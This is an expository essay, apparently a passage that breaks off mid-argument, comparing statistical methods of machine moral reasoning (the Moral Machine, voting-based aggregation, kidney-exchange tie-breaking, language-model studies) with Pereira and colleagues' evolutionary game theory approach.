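# Statistical and psychologically grounded approaches to machine moral reasoning about dilemmas

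## What the dispute is about

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 systems that researchers had built or described in enough detail for others to build. One dispute in the field is about what a machine should consult when every option does serious harm. Some researchers would give it a statistical model of how people judge such cases, while others would give it a model of the mental capacities and group life that produce moral behaviour.

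A self-driving car's brakes fail in front of a crossing. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. The case comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), who collected some 40 million such decisions from visitors to a website.

The statistical approach would use that record. Each entry shows who would die in each outcome and which outcome the visitor preferred. A researcher can use many entries to estimate how much weight people give to a victim's age, a red light, or a seat inside the car, and then work out which outcome most people would choose here. The entries don't include visitors' reasons, so if one visitor keeps the car on course to save the boy and another does so because she thinks a car should never leave its lane,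 their entries will be identical.

The psychologically grounded approach would use a model of agents rather than an archive of verdicts. These agents recognise each other's intentions, make promises, feel guilt, imagine what they might have done instead, and have to go on living together afterwards. For the car, that would presumably mean asking what passengers and pedestrians were entitled to expect of it, and how people would behave at crossings once they knew that cars swerve to avoid anyone who ignores the signal. This is an extrapolation, because the approach's sharpest recent statement, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021), rests on abstract games of cooperation that do not involve cars.

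Both approaches start from people rather than from a moral theory. Researchers call a machine "top-down" if its designers give it principles to apply, and "bottom-up" if its ethics come from data or experience. A model fitted to human judgements is bottom-up, and Pereira and colleagues claim the same label for their simulations, in which moral behaviour emerges from the interaction of many agents. To make an ethical machine, someone still has to turn the judgements or the simulation into a rule for the car. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded from their survey lists of human judgements that no system uses and unvalidated simulations of how ethics emerges.

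### Moral dilemmas and social dilemmas

The word "dilemma" covers two quite different problems in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A moral dilemma, in the broad sense that suits work on machines, is a case in which every option violates or sacrifices something morally important. Philosophers often use a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent faces a dilemma when morality requires her to do each of two actions and she can do either but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. This is not a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon on time. The mother's choice in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*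 is a better candidate. A guard in a Nazi camp tells her to choose which of her two children will die, and says he will have both killed if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child, so ranking moral rules cannot help her decide.

Philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist. A well-known argument against them supposes that an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. If she ought to do each, then she ought to do both. But "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so it is also false that she ought to do both, which is a contradiction. Defenders of dilemmas reject either the inference from "each" to "both" or the principle that "ought" implies "can". Opponents accept both principles and say that Sophie's duty was only to save one child or the other.

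The charge that statistical models perpetuate people's moral mistakes applies only to cases that have a right answer. If a hard case has one, most people may still get it wrong, and a model of their judgements will then get it wrong too. But if the case is a genuine dilemma, or if either option is permissible, it makes little sense to call the majority's choice a mistake.

The best-known case in the broad sense is the trolley problem, devised by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In the original version, as Inside Science retells it, the driver of a tram with failed brakes can steer it onto a track where it will kill one person or onto another where it will kill five. The brake-failure case derives from it. In both, one agent makes a single choice between harms to other people, and nobody else's choice matters. The agent can't avoid the decision by doing nothing, because a car without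 brakes would then drive straight on. Some authors would forbid machines to act on their own where people cannot agree on the ethical course, but Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a decision with moral weight.

A social dilemma has a different shape. Each person gains by not cooperating, or risks a loss by cooperating alone, and yet all of them do better if enough cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects, A and B, who cannot communicate. Each may confess or stay silent, and the sentences depend on what both of them do. Pereira and colleagues use these terms:

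| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 6 years each | A serves 10 years, B serves 2 |
| **A confesses** | A serves 2 years, B serves 10 | 8 years each |

If B stays silent, A serves two years by confessing and six by staying silent. If B confesses, A serves eight years by confessing and ten by staying silent. Confessing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both confess and serve eight years each, although they would have served six each if both had stayed silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, not with the police), and confessing counts as defecting.

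It is unclear whether the two suspects can keep cooperating when each is better off not doing so. They would agree that six years each is better than eight, so nobody needs to judge which outcome is the lesser evil.

A self-driving car can pose both a moral dilemma and a social dilemma. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015 on cars that might have to sacrifice their own passengers, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper with annotations. In one survey, which posed the moral dilemma, 76% of 182 participants judged it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 259 participants imagined riding in such a car with a companion and rated how likely they were to buy it, on a scale of 1 to 100. When the companion was a family member, the median was 19, compared with 50 for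 a car that protected its passengers at all costs. People wanted others to drive the self-sacrificing car but preferred not to ride in it themselves, which is a social dilemma. The usual remedy is for the state to enforce the cooperative choice, but participants disapproved of that and were less willing to buy a car under such a rule. The researchers warned that regulation might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

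A survey uncovered this social dilemma, but a record of moral verdicts alone would not have revealed it. Statistical methods can therefore be used to detect social dilemmas as well as to study moral ones, if researchers ask people both what they approve of and what they would do.

### Evolutionary game theory

Pereira and colleagues study social dilemmas with evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread in a population according to their payoffs. Each individual follows a strategy and plays against others, and the more successful strategies become more common in the next round. Individuals don't have to work out their best move, as the highly rational players of classical game theory do. Strategies may spread biologically, when successful individuals leave more offspring, or culturally, when people imitate whoever does better, which is called social learning.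 Modellers usually also add mutation, so that new strategies keep appearing, and often cap the size of the population to represent scarce resources.

For example, suppose the prison terms above apply in a large population where 90% stay silent, 10% confess, and pairs meet at random. A silent player can expect 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 years, and a confessor 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 years. Confessors do much better, so others copy them and their share grows. When the population is evenly split, silence brings an expected 8 years and confession 5. Confession is the better reply to either choice, so its share keeps growing until everyone confesses. Each player who switches to confession shortens their own expected sentence, but the average sentence rises from about 6 years to 8.

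The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the general form of this result. In any prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, and *S* for cooperating against a defector. If *p* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns on average *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* and a defector earns *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. The defector's average is higher for every *p*, so cooperators die out. Universal defection is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that when nearly everyone follows the strategy, a few individuals using a different one cannot spread.

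Yet people do cooperate, so the plain model must be missing something. One candidate is who meets whom. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid and let them play only with their neighbours. With *R* = 1.1, *P* = 0.1 and *S* = 0, defection still took over when *T* was 2.8, but cooperators and defectors coexisted when *T* was 1.2. Another candidate is memory, which lets players who meet repeatedly punish a betrayal or refuse to deal with the betrayer again. Pereira and colleagues add psychological capacities such as guilt, apology and the recognition of intentions, alone or in combination, and compare the results with populations that lack them. If cooperation survives only where agents have a given capacity, the researchers take that as evidence of what the capacity contributes to moral life. As the grid shows, the result can depend on the payoffs and on who meets whom,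 so any such finding applies to the conditions the researchers modelled.

### Counterfactuals

One of those capacities is counterfactual thinking. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a woman drives to the station, gets stuck in traffic and misses her train. She thinks, "If I had cycled, I would have caught it." This may be true even though she did neither, and it is useful because she can cycle tomorrow. If she relied on social learning alone, she would have to wait until she saw a neighbour arrive in time by bicycle, and then copy him.

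Counterfactuals also help to settle who is responsible for a harm. On a view that Pereira and colleagues describe as dominant in law and recent philosophy, we judge whether someone caused a harm by comparing what happened after she acted with what would have happened if she had not.

Counterfactual thinking does not always make people more cooperative. Suppose a suspect in a prisoner's dilemma stayed silent while his partner confessed, and is now serving ten years. Had he also confessed, he would be serving eight. If both had stayed silent, he would be serving six years, but would have served only two had he confessed. Whatever his partner did, he would have done better to confess. This fits what Pereira and colleagues report, which is that counterfactual thinking has limited impact on cooperation when players don't need to coordinate, but increases it significantly when they do, as when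 a joint project succeeds only if enough people join.

### Describing moral judgement and justifying it

The claim that the car ought to stay on course is a moral one, and it needs a justification. A better survey could refute the descriptive claim that most people would keep the car on course, but it could not by itself refute the moral claim, since most people may be wrong.

The distinction is easy to lose because the beliefs being described are about what ought to be done. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* point out, a researcher who studies the causes of such beliefs takes on no moral commitment by doing so. Awad and colleagues maintain the distinction when they write that policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know what it is.

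Evolutionary models leave the same gap between facts and rules. They show that cooperation spreads among agents who feel guilt, which is a fact about a model and perhaps also about human history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that a moral philosopher who asks where morality comes from is more likely to want a justification of its principles than an account of its origins. Deriving a rule for a machine from either kind of fact requires a further premise about what matters. Awad and colleagues argue, on practical grounds, that citizens will reject cars whose ethics they do not share, so even a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless without public support. Pereira and colleagues appeal to sustainability and global benefit. Both premises are reasonable, but neither follows from the data or the simulations.

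### The objection and the three questions

Pereira and colleagues object that statistical models used to solve moral dilemmas are "blind" to the natural constraints on moral agents. They add that such models risk perpetuating mistakes, because the most common solution may not be a good one. Judging by their models, the constraints include limits on what agents can know, compute, feel and do, and on what they can sustain among others when resources are scarce. The objection is to inferring what a machine should choose from what people have usually chosen, rather than to statistics as such, since their own work borrows methods from statistical physics.

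The two positions differ on three questions. One is whether statistical models copy human errors. Combining many judgements can cancel out mistakes that point in different directions, but not a systematic bias that many people share. How much of the error in moral judgement comes from shared bias is an empirical question.

Proponents of the two approaches also disagree about whether adding psychology improves a model. A model that represents guilt and intentions may be closer to how people think and still predict their judgements no better than a model fitted directly to those judgements. Even if it did predict them better, a machine using it would not necessarily act better.

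The dispute is also about whether human limits should bind a machine. Guilt may be useful to people because they are tempted to defect, and a self-driving car has no such temptation unless its designers build one in. But the car will share the road with people who are tempted, and a rule they cannot accept may fail even if it seems good in theory.

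## Learning moral choices from many people's judgements

The statistical approach is easiest to assess when one can follow every step from a person's opinion to a machine's decision. Researchers have built such a process for self-driving cars, starting with the Moral Machine, the website that collected the 40 million decisions, and ending with a program that can choose between two collisions in a fraction of a second.

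### The Moral Machine

In each session, visitors to the website judge 13 brake failures like the one in the opening example. For each one, they answer "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of two outcomes. One outcome kills a group of one to five characters and spares a second group, and the other does the reverse. Awad and colleagues drew the groups from 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal, a homeless person, a dog and a cat.

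Twelve of the 13 accidents test a particular contrast, with two each for gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The other accident is entirely random. The website also randomly varies which group survives if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors give about 26 million possible accidents. More than 2.3 million people took part.

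A single accident can't show how much age matters, because the two groups usually differ in several ways at once. Awad and colleagues therefore used conjoint analysis, a survey method for separating the effects of attributes that people judge together. Because of the random assignment, over millions of accidents the younger groups are in the car about as often as the older ones, and cross on red about as often, so these differences balance out. The researchers can then estimate the effect of age by subtracting the rate at which visitors spared older characters from the rate at which they spared younger ones. Statisticians call the result the average marginal component effect.

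The effect for age was 0.49. In a direct choice between young and old, that would mean visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show who disagrees with whom. It would be about the same if three quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest never did, or if every visitor spared the young three times in four.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The characters they spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. When a girl appeared alone, her probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than that of an adult man or woman.

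Some of these preferences conflict with official advice. In 2017 a German ethics commission published rules for automated driving, which Awad and colleagues describe as the only such official guidelines at the time. The commission agreed with the public that human life comes before animal life, and it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age. The researchers warn that a government that follows the commission will have to explain itself when a car sacrifices children.

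Almost half a million visitors also filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine effects, and grouping countries with similar effects produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also put less weight on sparing people over pets, and more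 on sparing women and the fit.

The differences correlate with wider features of a society. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its moral preferences did too (a correlation of 0.49). The researchers take these patterns as a sign that the data measure something real. That seems right, since random clicking would not produce them. But the patterns also make it harder to generalise about what people prefer, because a car programmed to follow the worldwide average would poorly match the preferences of some countries.

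Awad and colleagues list several other weaknesses in the record. Visitors chose to take part, so they probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars more than they resemble whole populations. The accidents involve no uncertainty, whereas on a real road it would be uncertain whether a shape was a child and whether a collision would kill. Visitors also gave their opinions before driverless cars were common, and those opinions may change once there are real victims. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray add that a forced choice between two groups gives visitors no way to ask for equal treatment.

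### From recorded choices to a decision

The Moral Machine's creators wanted to find out how people judge these cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues realised in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) that the same data could be used to automate the decisions. Their system has four steps: collect comparisons, learn a model of each voter, summarise the models as a single model, and aggregate preferences when a dilemma arises. They intend it as a last resort, for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law does not settle.

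For the first step, they used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, whom they call voters, an average of about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, or features. Twenty count the characters of each type, one gives the total number of characters, and the other two record whether the group is in the car and whether it is crossing legally.

The second step gives each voter a separate model. It assumes that a voter attaches a weight to every feature, and that an outcome's mean utility (roughly, how acceptable the voter finds it on average) is the weighted sum of its features:

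*μ(x)* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₂₃*x*₂₃

Here *x*₁ to *x*₂₃ are the features of outcome *x*, and *β*₁ to *β*₂₃ are the voter's weights. A weight may be negative, as expected for a feature that makes an outcome worse.

People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model adds a random amount to the mean utility each time the voter considers an outcome. This amount follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance ½. The voter then picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. When two such random amounts are subtracted, the variance of the difference is 1, so the probability that the voter prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is

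P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*μ(x)* − *μ(z)*)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the mean utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If *x* is ahead by 1, it is about 84%, and if *x* is ahead by 2, about 98%. A computer searches for the weights under which the voter's recorded choices would have been most probable. The mathematics is convenient here, because the function it has to maximise has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

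Running 1.3 million voters' models would take too long when a car's brakes have failed. The third step therefore replaces them, before the car leaves the factory, with one summary model whose weight for each feature is the average of all the voters' weights. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, among models of this form, the average comes closest to the voters' mean utilities by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

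In the last step, the car computes the mean utility of each available outcome under the summary model and chooses the outcome with the highest. The paper's main theorem connects this step to voting, though the resemblance may not be obvious.

Voting rules often pick different winners from the same ballots. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Under the Borda count, each ballot gives every option points according to its position, and the highest total wins. Under Copeland's rule, the winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority contests. An engineer's choice of rule could therefore decide the outcome. The theorem shows that this problem goes away if the voters' rankings follow the summary model, because the option with the highest mean utility then comes first or ties for first under every standard voting rule. A rule is standard in this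 sense if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because voters ranked it higher.

The proof compares each ranking with the one produced by swapping two options and leaving the rest in place. If staying on course has a higher mean utility than swerving, then under the model any ranking that places staying above swerving is at least as common as its swapped version. Staying therefore has at least as much support as swerving in every such comparison, so there is no basis for a reasonable rule to choose swerving over staying.

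Noothigattu and colleagues also show that, with the Borda count or Copeland's rule, the decision is stable, meaning that the winner stays the same if a losing option becomes unavailable. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the result to other ways of defining when one option beats another, and again found that many rules agree on the winner. They see this as useful because a designer who has to justify a car's decision can appeal to the merits of all these rules at once.

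The agreement comes from the model, however, and real voters can form a Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Every option then loses to some other. Fioravanti and colleagues point out that because of such cycles, no voting rule can always meet the most demanding standard. The summary model can't contain a cycle, because it gives each outcome a single mean utility and numbers can always be put in order. So the theorem shows that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the summary exists, but it doesn't show that the summary represents the voters.

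### Three voters and one dilemma

An invented example shows how the system works and how it can go wrong. If the car stays on course, it kills two pedestrians crossing on red. If it swerves, it kills its only passenger, who has done nothing illegal. The example uses only two features: the number of deaths and whether the dead had obeyed the law (1 if so, 0 if not). Staying is represented as (2, 0) and swerving as (1, 1).

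Suppose that the learning step has produced these weights for three voters:

| | Weight per death | Weight if the dead obeyed the law | Mean utility of staying | Mean utility of swerving | Probability of preferring to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 73% |
| Ben | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −2.0 | 73% |
| Cara | −1.8 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.1 | 7% |
| **Summary model** | **−1.0** | **−0.9** | **−2.0** | **−1.9** | **46%** |

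For Ann, staying causes two deaths at −0.5 each, for a total of −1.0. Swerving causes one death at −0.5, with a further −1.1 because the passenger had obeyed the law, for a total of −1.6. Staying scores 0.6 higher, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so under the model she chooses to stay about 73% of the time. Ben's weights differ, but the gap between his two totals is the same. Cara cares much more about the number of deaths and would almost always swerve.

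The summary model averages each column of weights. Swerving comes out ahead by 0.1, so the car swerves and kills its passenger.

Yet two of the three voters would rather it stayed on course. The average gives Cara more influence because her weights imply a larger gap, which in this model means that she answers more consistently. The system therefore treats consistency as strength of feeling. Some people will welcome this, since a nearly indifferent majority arguably should give way to a minority that cares a great deal. But a voter may also be consistent because she applies a crude rule without thinking, and the two cases look the same in the data.

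The summary can even give a different answer from the individual models it replaces. Averaging the three voters' probabilities instead of their weights gives staying a bare majority of 50.6%. The example is deliberately close, and such cases might be rare in a system with more voters, but their frequency can be measured.

### How accurate the system is

Noothigattu and colleagues tested 3,000 dilemmas using the Moral Machine data. For each, they estimated the outcome that the 1.3 million individual models would elect under the Borda count, and compared it with the summary model's choice. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten. Cases like the one above are therefore uncommon, and the shortcut that makes a split-second decision possible rarely changes the outcome.

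These percentages compare one model with many individual models, so they don't measure how often the car does what people want. They could be just as high if every individual model were poor. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test the individual models in the same way, because nobody knows which outcome the actual voters would have elected.

In tests on simulated voters with known weights, voting by the learned models produced the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% when each had made 100. These tests used 20 voters, ten features and five options. Doubling the features to 20 reduced accuracy at 30 comparisons to 74.6%. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter, so most of the individual models must be rough estimates. But doubling the simulated voters to 40, with ten features, raised accuracy at 30 comparisons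 to 89.3%, and the real data have more than a million voters. A later model by Kim and colleagues, which assumes that voters' weights come from a common distribution, predicts the recorded choices better.

A more favourable test came from 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh. Noothigattu and colleagues report that some of their team joined a project there to decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each donation of food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered as many as 100 comparisons. Models built from these answers predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This is better evidence for the approach than the car results because it concerns what people actually chose, and because those people knew the problem and had a stake in the answer.

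### Which features may count

A model that learns from the Moral Machine will give some weight to a victim's gender and profession, because the website showed these details and visitors responded to them. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this is contentious. Statistical learning can estimate how much a feature matters to people, but someone first has to decide which features to include.

One answer is to ask the public to make that decision too. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney transplants in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these patient-donor pairs trade, and each donor gives a kidney to the patient in another pair. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants.

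Sometimes there is a tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not with both, so one patient with type B will go without a transplant. With an ordinary algorithm, the choice depends on details of the software, but Freedman and colleagues wanted to base it on human values. They used their method only to break ties, so it never reduces the number of transplants to favour a patient.

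The researchers began by asking 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as an attribute to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 mentions for and 5 against, general health had 44 for and 9 against, and having dependents had 18 for and 5 against. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable factor. The instructions had given age as an example, which the researchers say probably raised its score.

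They kept the top three attributes and gave each two values, which made eight kinds of patient: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 participants judged all 28 possible pairs. They chose the healthy young patient who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons in which that patient appeared. Age was not decisive by itself, since a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 56.1% of comparisons, while a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen in only 43.5%.

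Freedman and colleagues used these choices to estimate a weight for each kind of patient. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that the chance that a random person prefers one patient to another is proportional to the patient's weight. If 90% of people would choose the first patient, that patient's weight is nine times the second's. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using these weights as measures of social benefit, since near-unanimous agreement that a young patient should come first doesn't mean that her life is worth nine times as much. This is a good objection to the weights, but it may matter less in practice, because Freedman and colleagues found in simulations that only the order of the eight kinds of patient made much difference to who received a kidney.

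For patient-donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, the chance of a transplant rose or fell sharply with the patient's place in the order. Freedman and colleagues present this work as a demonstration and say that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

### Why anyone would decide this way

Freedman and colleagues give three reasons why moral decisions can't always be left to people. A self-driving car may have to act before anyone could respond. Some decisions, such as which advertisement to show, are too small to bother a person with individually, although together they matter. And in cases like kidney exchange, the moral choice is inseparable from a calculation that nobody could do by hand.

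Philosophers don't agree on moral principles, and Noothigattu and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They settle instead for what society would accept. Their approach lets a designer add a legal or ethical rule whenever one becomes available, and rely on the voters' judgements where no rule applies. Under the German guidelines, a designer would presumably have to remove age before fitting the model.

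The second argument is that a group may judge better than its members. Conitzer and colleagues, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggest that combining many people's moral views could produce a system morally better than any individual, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". Suppose one voter's weight for children is too high because he has just become a father, and another's is too low because she misread the pictures. If such errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, averaging over 1.3 million voters divides the typical error by more than 1,100. This is also why the simulated system improved when the researchers added voters. However, the researchers had made those voters' errors independent, and real voters may share a bias.

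These two arguments are harder to reconcile than they seem, because voters can be mistaken only if hard cases have right answers, and if they do, the public's view needs a better defence than the lack of an alternative. The most plausible way to reconcile them is to define a mistake as a departure from what the voter would choose with more information and time. This fits the worry of Noothigattu and colleagues that visitors may know too little about the dilemmas or spend too little time on them. On that reading, aggregation recovers what people would choose under better conditions but doesn't correct what they sincerely believe.

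A third argument is that self-driving cars will impose risks on everyone who uses the roads, so people arguably have a claim to be consulted about how those risks are distributed. Awad and colleagues write that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the matter alone, and they hope their experiment will lead governments to organise inclusive public consultations. This may be the strongest of the three arguments because it holds even if the majority is wrong, since people who lose a fair vote have still had a say. The Moral Machine does not meet the standard this argument sets. Its visitors selected themselves, most of them judged about a dozen cartoons, and nobody asked them whether a car should act on their answers. The food charity came much closer, because it asked the people affected and told them why it was asking.

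### Systems trained on text

The voting system can weigh only the features that its designers listed. If one of the pedestrians caused the brake failure, or stepped into the road to pull a child to safety, the model cannot take that into account. A system that takes descriptions in ordinary language is not limited to a fixed list.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an early attempt to learn moral judgement from text on a large scale. Delphi is a neural network that takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict, such as "it's wrong". It was trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements of everyday situations. Its verdicts were meant to change with context, so that it would approve of helping a friend but not of helping a friend to spread fake news. Human raters accepted about 92% of its answers. A journal version followed in *Nature Machine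 Intelligence* in 2025.

That is a high rate of agreement, over a far wider range of situations than brake failures. But most everyday situations are not dilemmas. Nearly everyone agrees about fake news, for example, and a system can score well by learning such shared judgements. Its score is much weaker evidence of how well it handles cases that divide people, which are the ones where a machine would most need guidance.

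Language models are more general still. Developers train them to predict text of all kinds and usually tune them further on human ratings of their answers. They can answer moral questions even though nobody has fitted them to a set of moral verdicts the way Noothigattu and colleagues fitted their models of voters. Researchers therefore have to test how far language models' answers agree with people's.

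In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) made the first large comparison of language models' choices with human preferences in Moral Machine accidents. Takemoto generated 50,000 accidents, described them in words, and presented them to models from 2023, though GPT-4 received only 10,000 because of the cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to human preferences. Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but often more strongly. Google's PaLM 2 was furthest from human preferences and slightly favoured saving fewer people. When asked for its reasons, it often replied that fewer people would die, even when its choice killed more. These models are long out of date, but the test shows that a model can justify a choice with a respectable reason that doesn't support it.

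In two studies, language models were not consistently utilitarian, though many people expect machines to be. Utilitarian here means willing to harm one person whenever that saves more. The alternative, usually called deontological, holds that some acts are wrong even if they save lives. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios that earlier researchers had put to 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English. These included the trolley problem and a case in which a hospital director must decide whether to take his own son off a ventilator to save five patients. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, likewise found that two still older models from the GPT-3.5 family were no more utilitarian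 than people. Like the human participants, the models were more willing to sacrifice someone at a distance than to push him off a bridge by hand.

So even these older models did not fit the stereotype of the calculating machine. But twelve scenarios are too few to show close agreement, and Barabadi and colleagues compared the models with a fairly uniform population, most of whom were Muslim. Moral judgements differed between countries in the Moral Machine data, so a model that matched this group well might match another badly.

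The most informative recent comparison also concerns kidney allocation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and completed the set 60 times. Human participants had faced the same choices in an earlier study.

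Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also tended to favour patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models matched people's choices when the patients differed only in their dependents, but not when they also differed in age or drinking. A model can thus match people's choices on each attribute separately and still trade the attributes off differently. Since dilemmas consist of such trade-offs, testing single attributes tends to make a model look closer to human judgement than it is.

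The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 choices, people chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of responses. For the eight models with tabulated figures, the share ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. When respondents could decline to choose, for example by flipping a coin, people sometimes did so, but the models rarely did.

The human figure measures disagreement among many people, whereas each model's figure comes from asking the same system 60 times, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. The comparison still matters because a widely used model takes the place of many advisers. If thousands of hospitals asked the same model, patients would get one opinion where they might have got several, and it would be hard to see that the question was ever in dispute. This is why Dickerson and colleagues want a model to reproduce the whole spread of human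 judgements, including disagreement and indecision, and not just the majority's choice. The voting system also ends in a single answer, though its designers can look up how the voters divided. A system that advises a doctor has time to report that people are split, unlike a car with no brakes, which has to do one thing or the other.

Dickerson and colleagues trained models on a small number of human decisions, using a method that changes only a small part of the model. This often narrowed the gap between the models' choices and people's and made the models more likely to express indecision, although their uncertainty still didn't fully match the human pattern. The result is encouraging for the statistical approach because it suggests designers can start with a general model and fit it to a chosen population, but they still have to choose that population. The people whose writing and ratings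 shape a language model did not vote on dilemmas about kidneys or cars, so a model can agree with the public without the public having been consulted.

Agreement may not be enough to win acceptance either. Garcia and colleagues showed 153 people answers to moral and non-moral scenarios, written by either people or GPT-3.5 models, and asked whether they agreed with each answer and who they thought had written it. In the hardest moral scenarios, such as pushing a man off a bridge, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. Yet they were less likely to agree with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have attributed an answer to a machine because they disliked it. If the bias is real, people might reject a decision from a car that they would have accepted from a driver, which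 complicates the case for building cars that share the public's ethics.

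## The argument that statistical models miss what constrains moral agents

Pereira and colleagues argue that a car could match the public's choices perfectly and still be guided by the wrong thing. Their 2021 paper mostly describes their own simulations and gives this argument against statistical models only a few sentences, so the reader has to fill in some of the steps.

### The premises

The argument begins with the claim that agreement doesn't show what is right. Historical data can reveal which solution a society, a generation or an ethnic group has preferred, but "consensus is not a reliable criterion for discerning the right thing to do". A model fitted to the verdicts of a slave-owning society would presumably have rated slavery as acceptable. Noothigattu and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only to find a decision that society would accept. The claim is harder to reconcile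 with the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out, because that hope depends on the average being a guide to the right answer.

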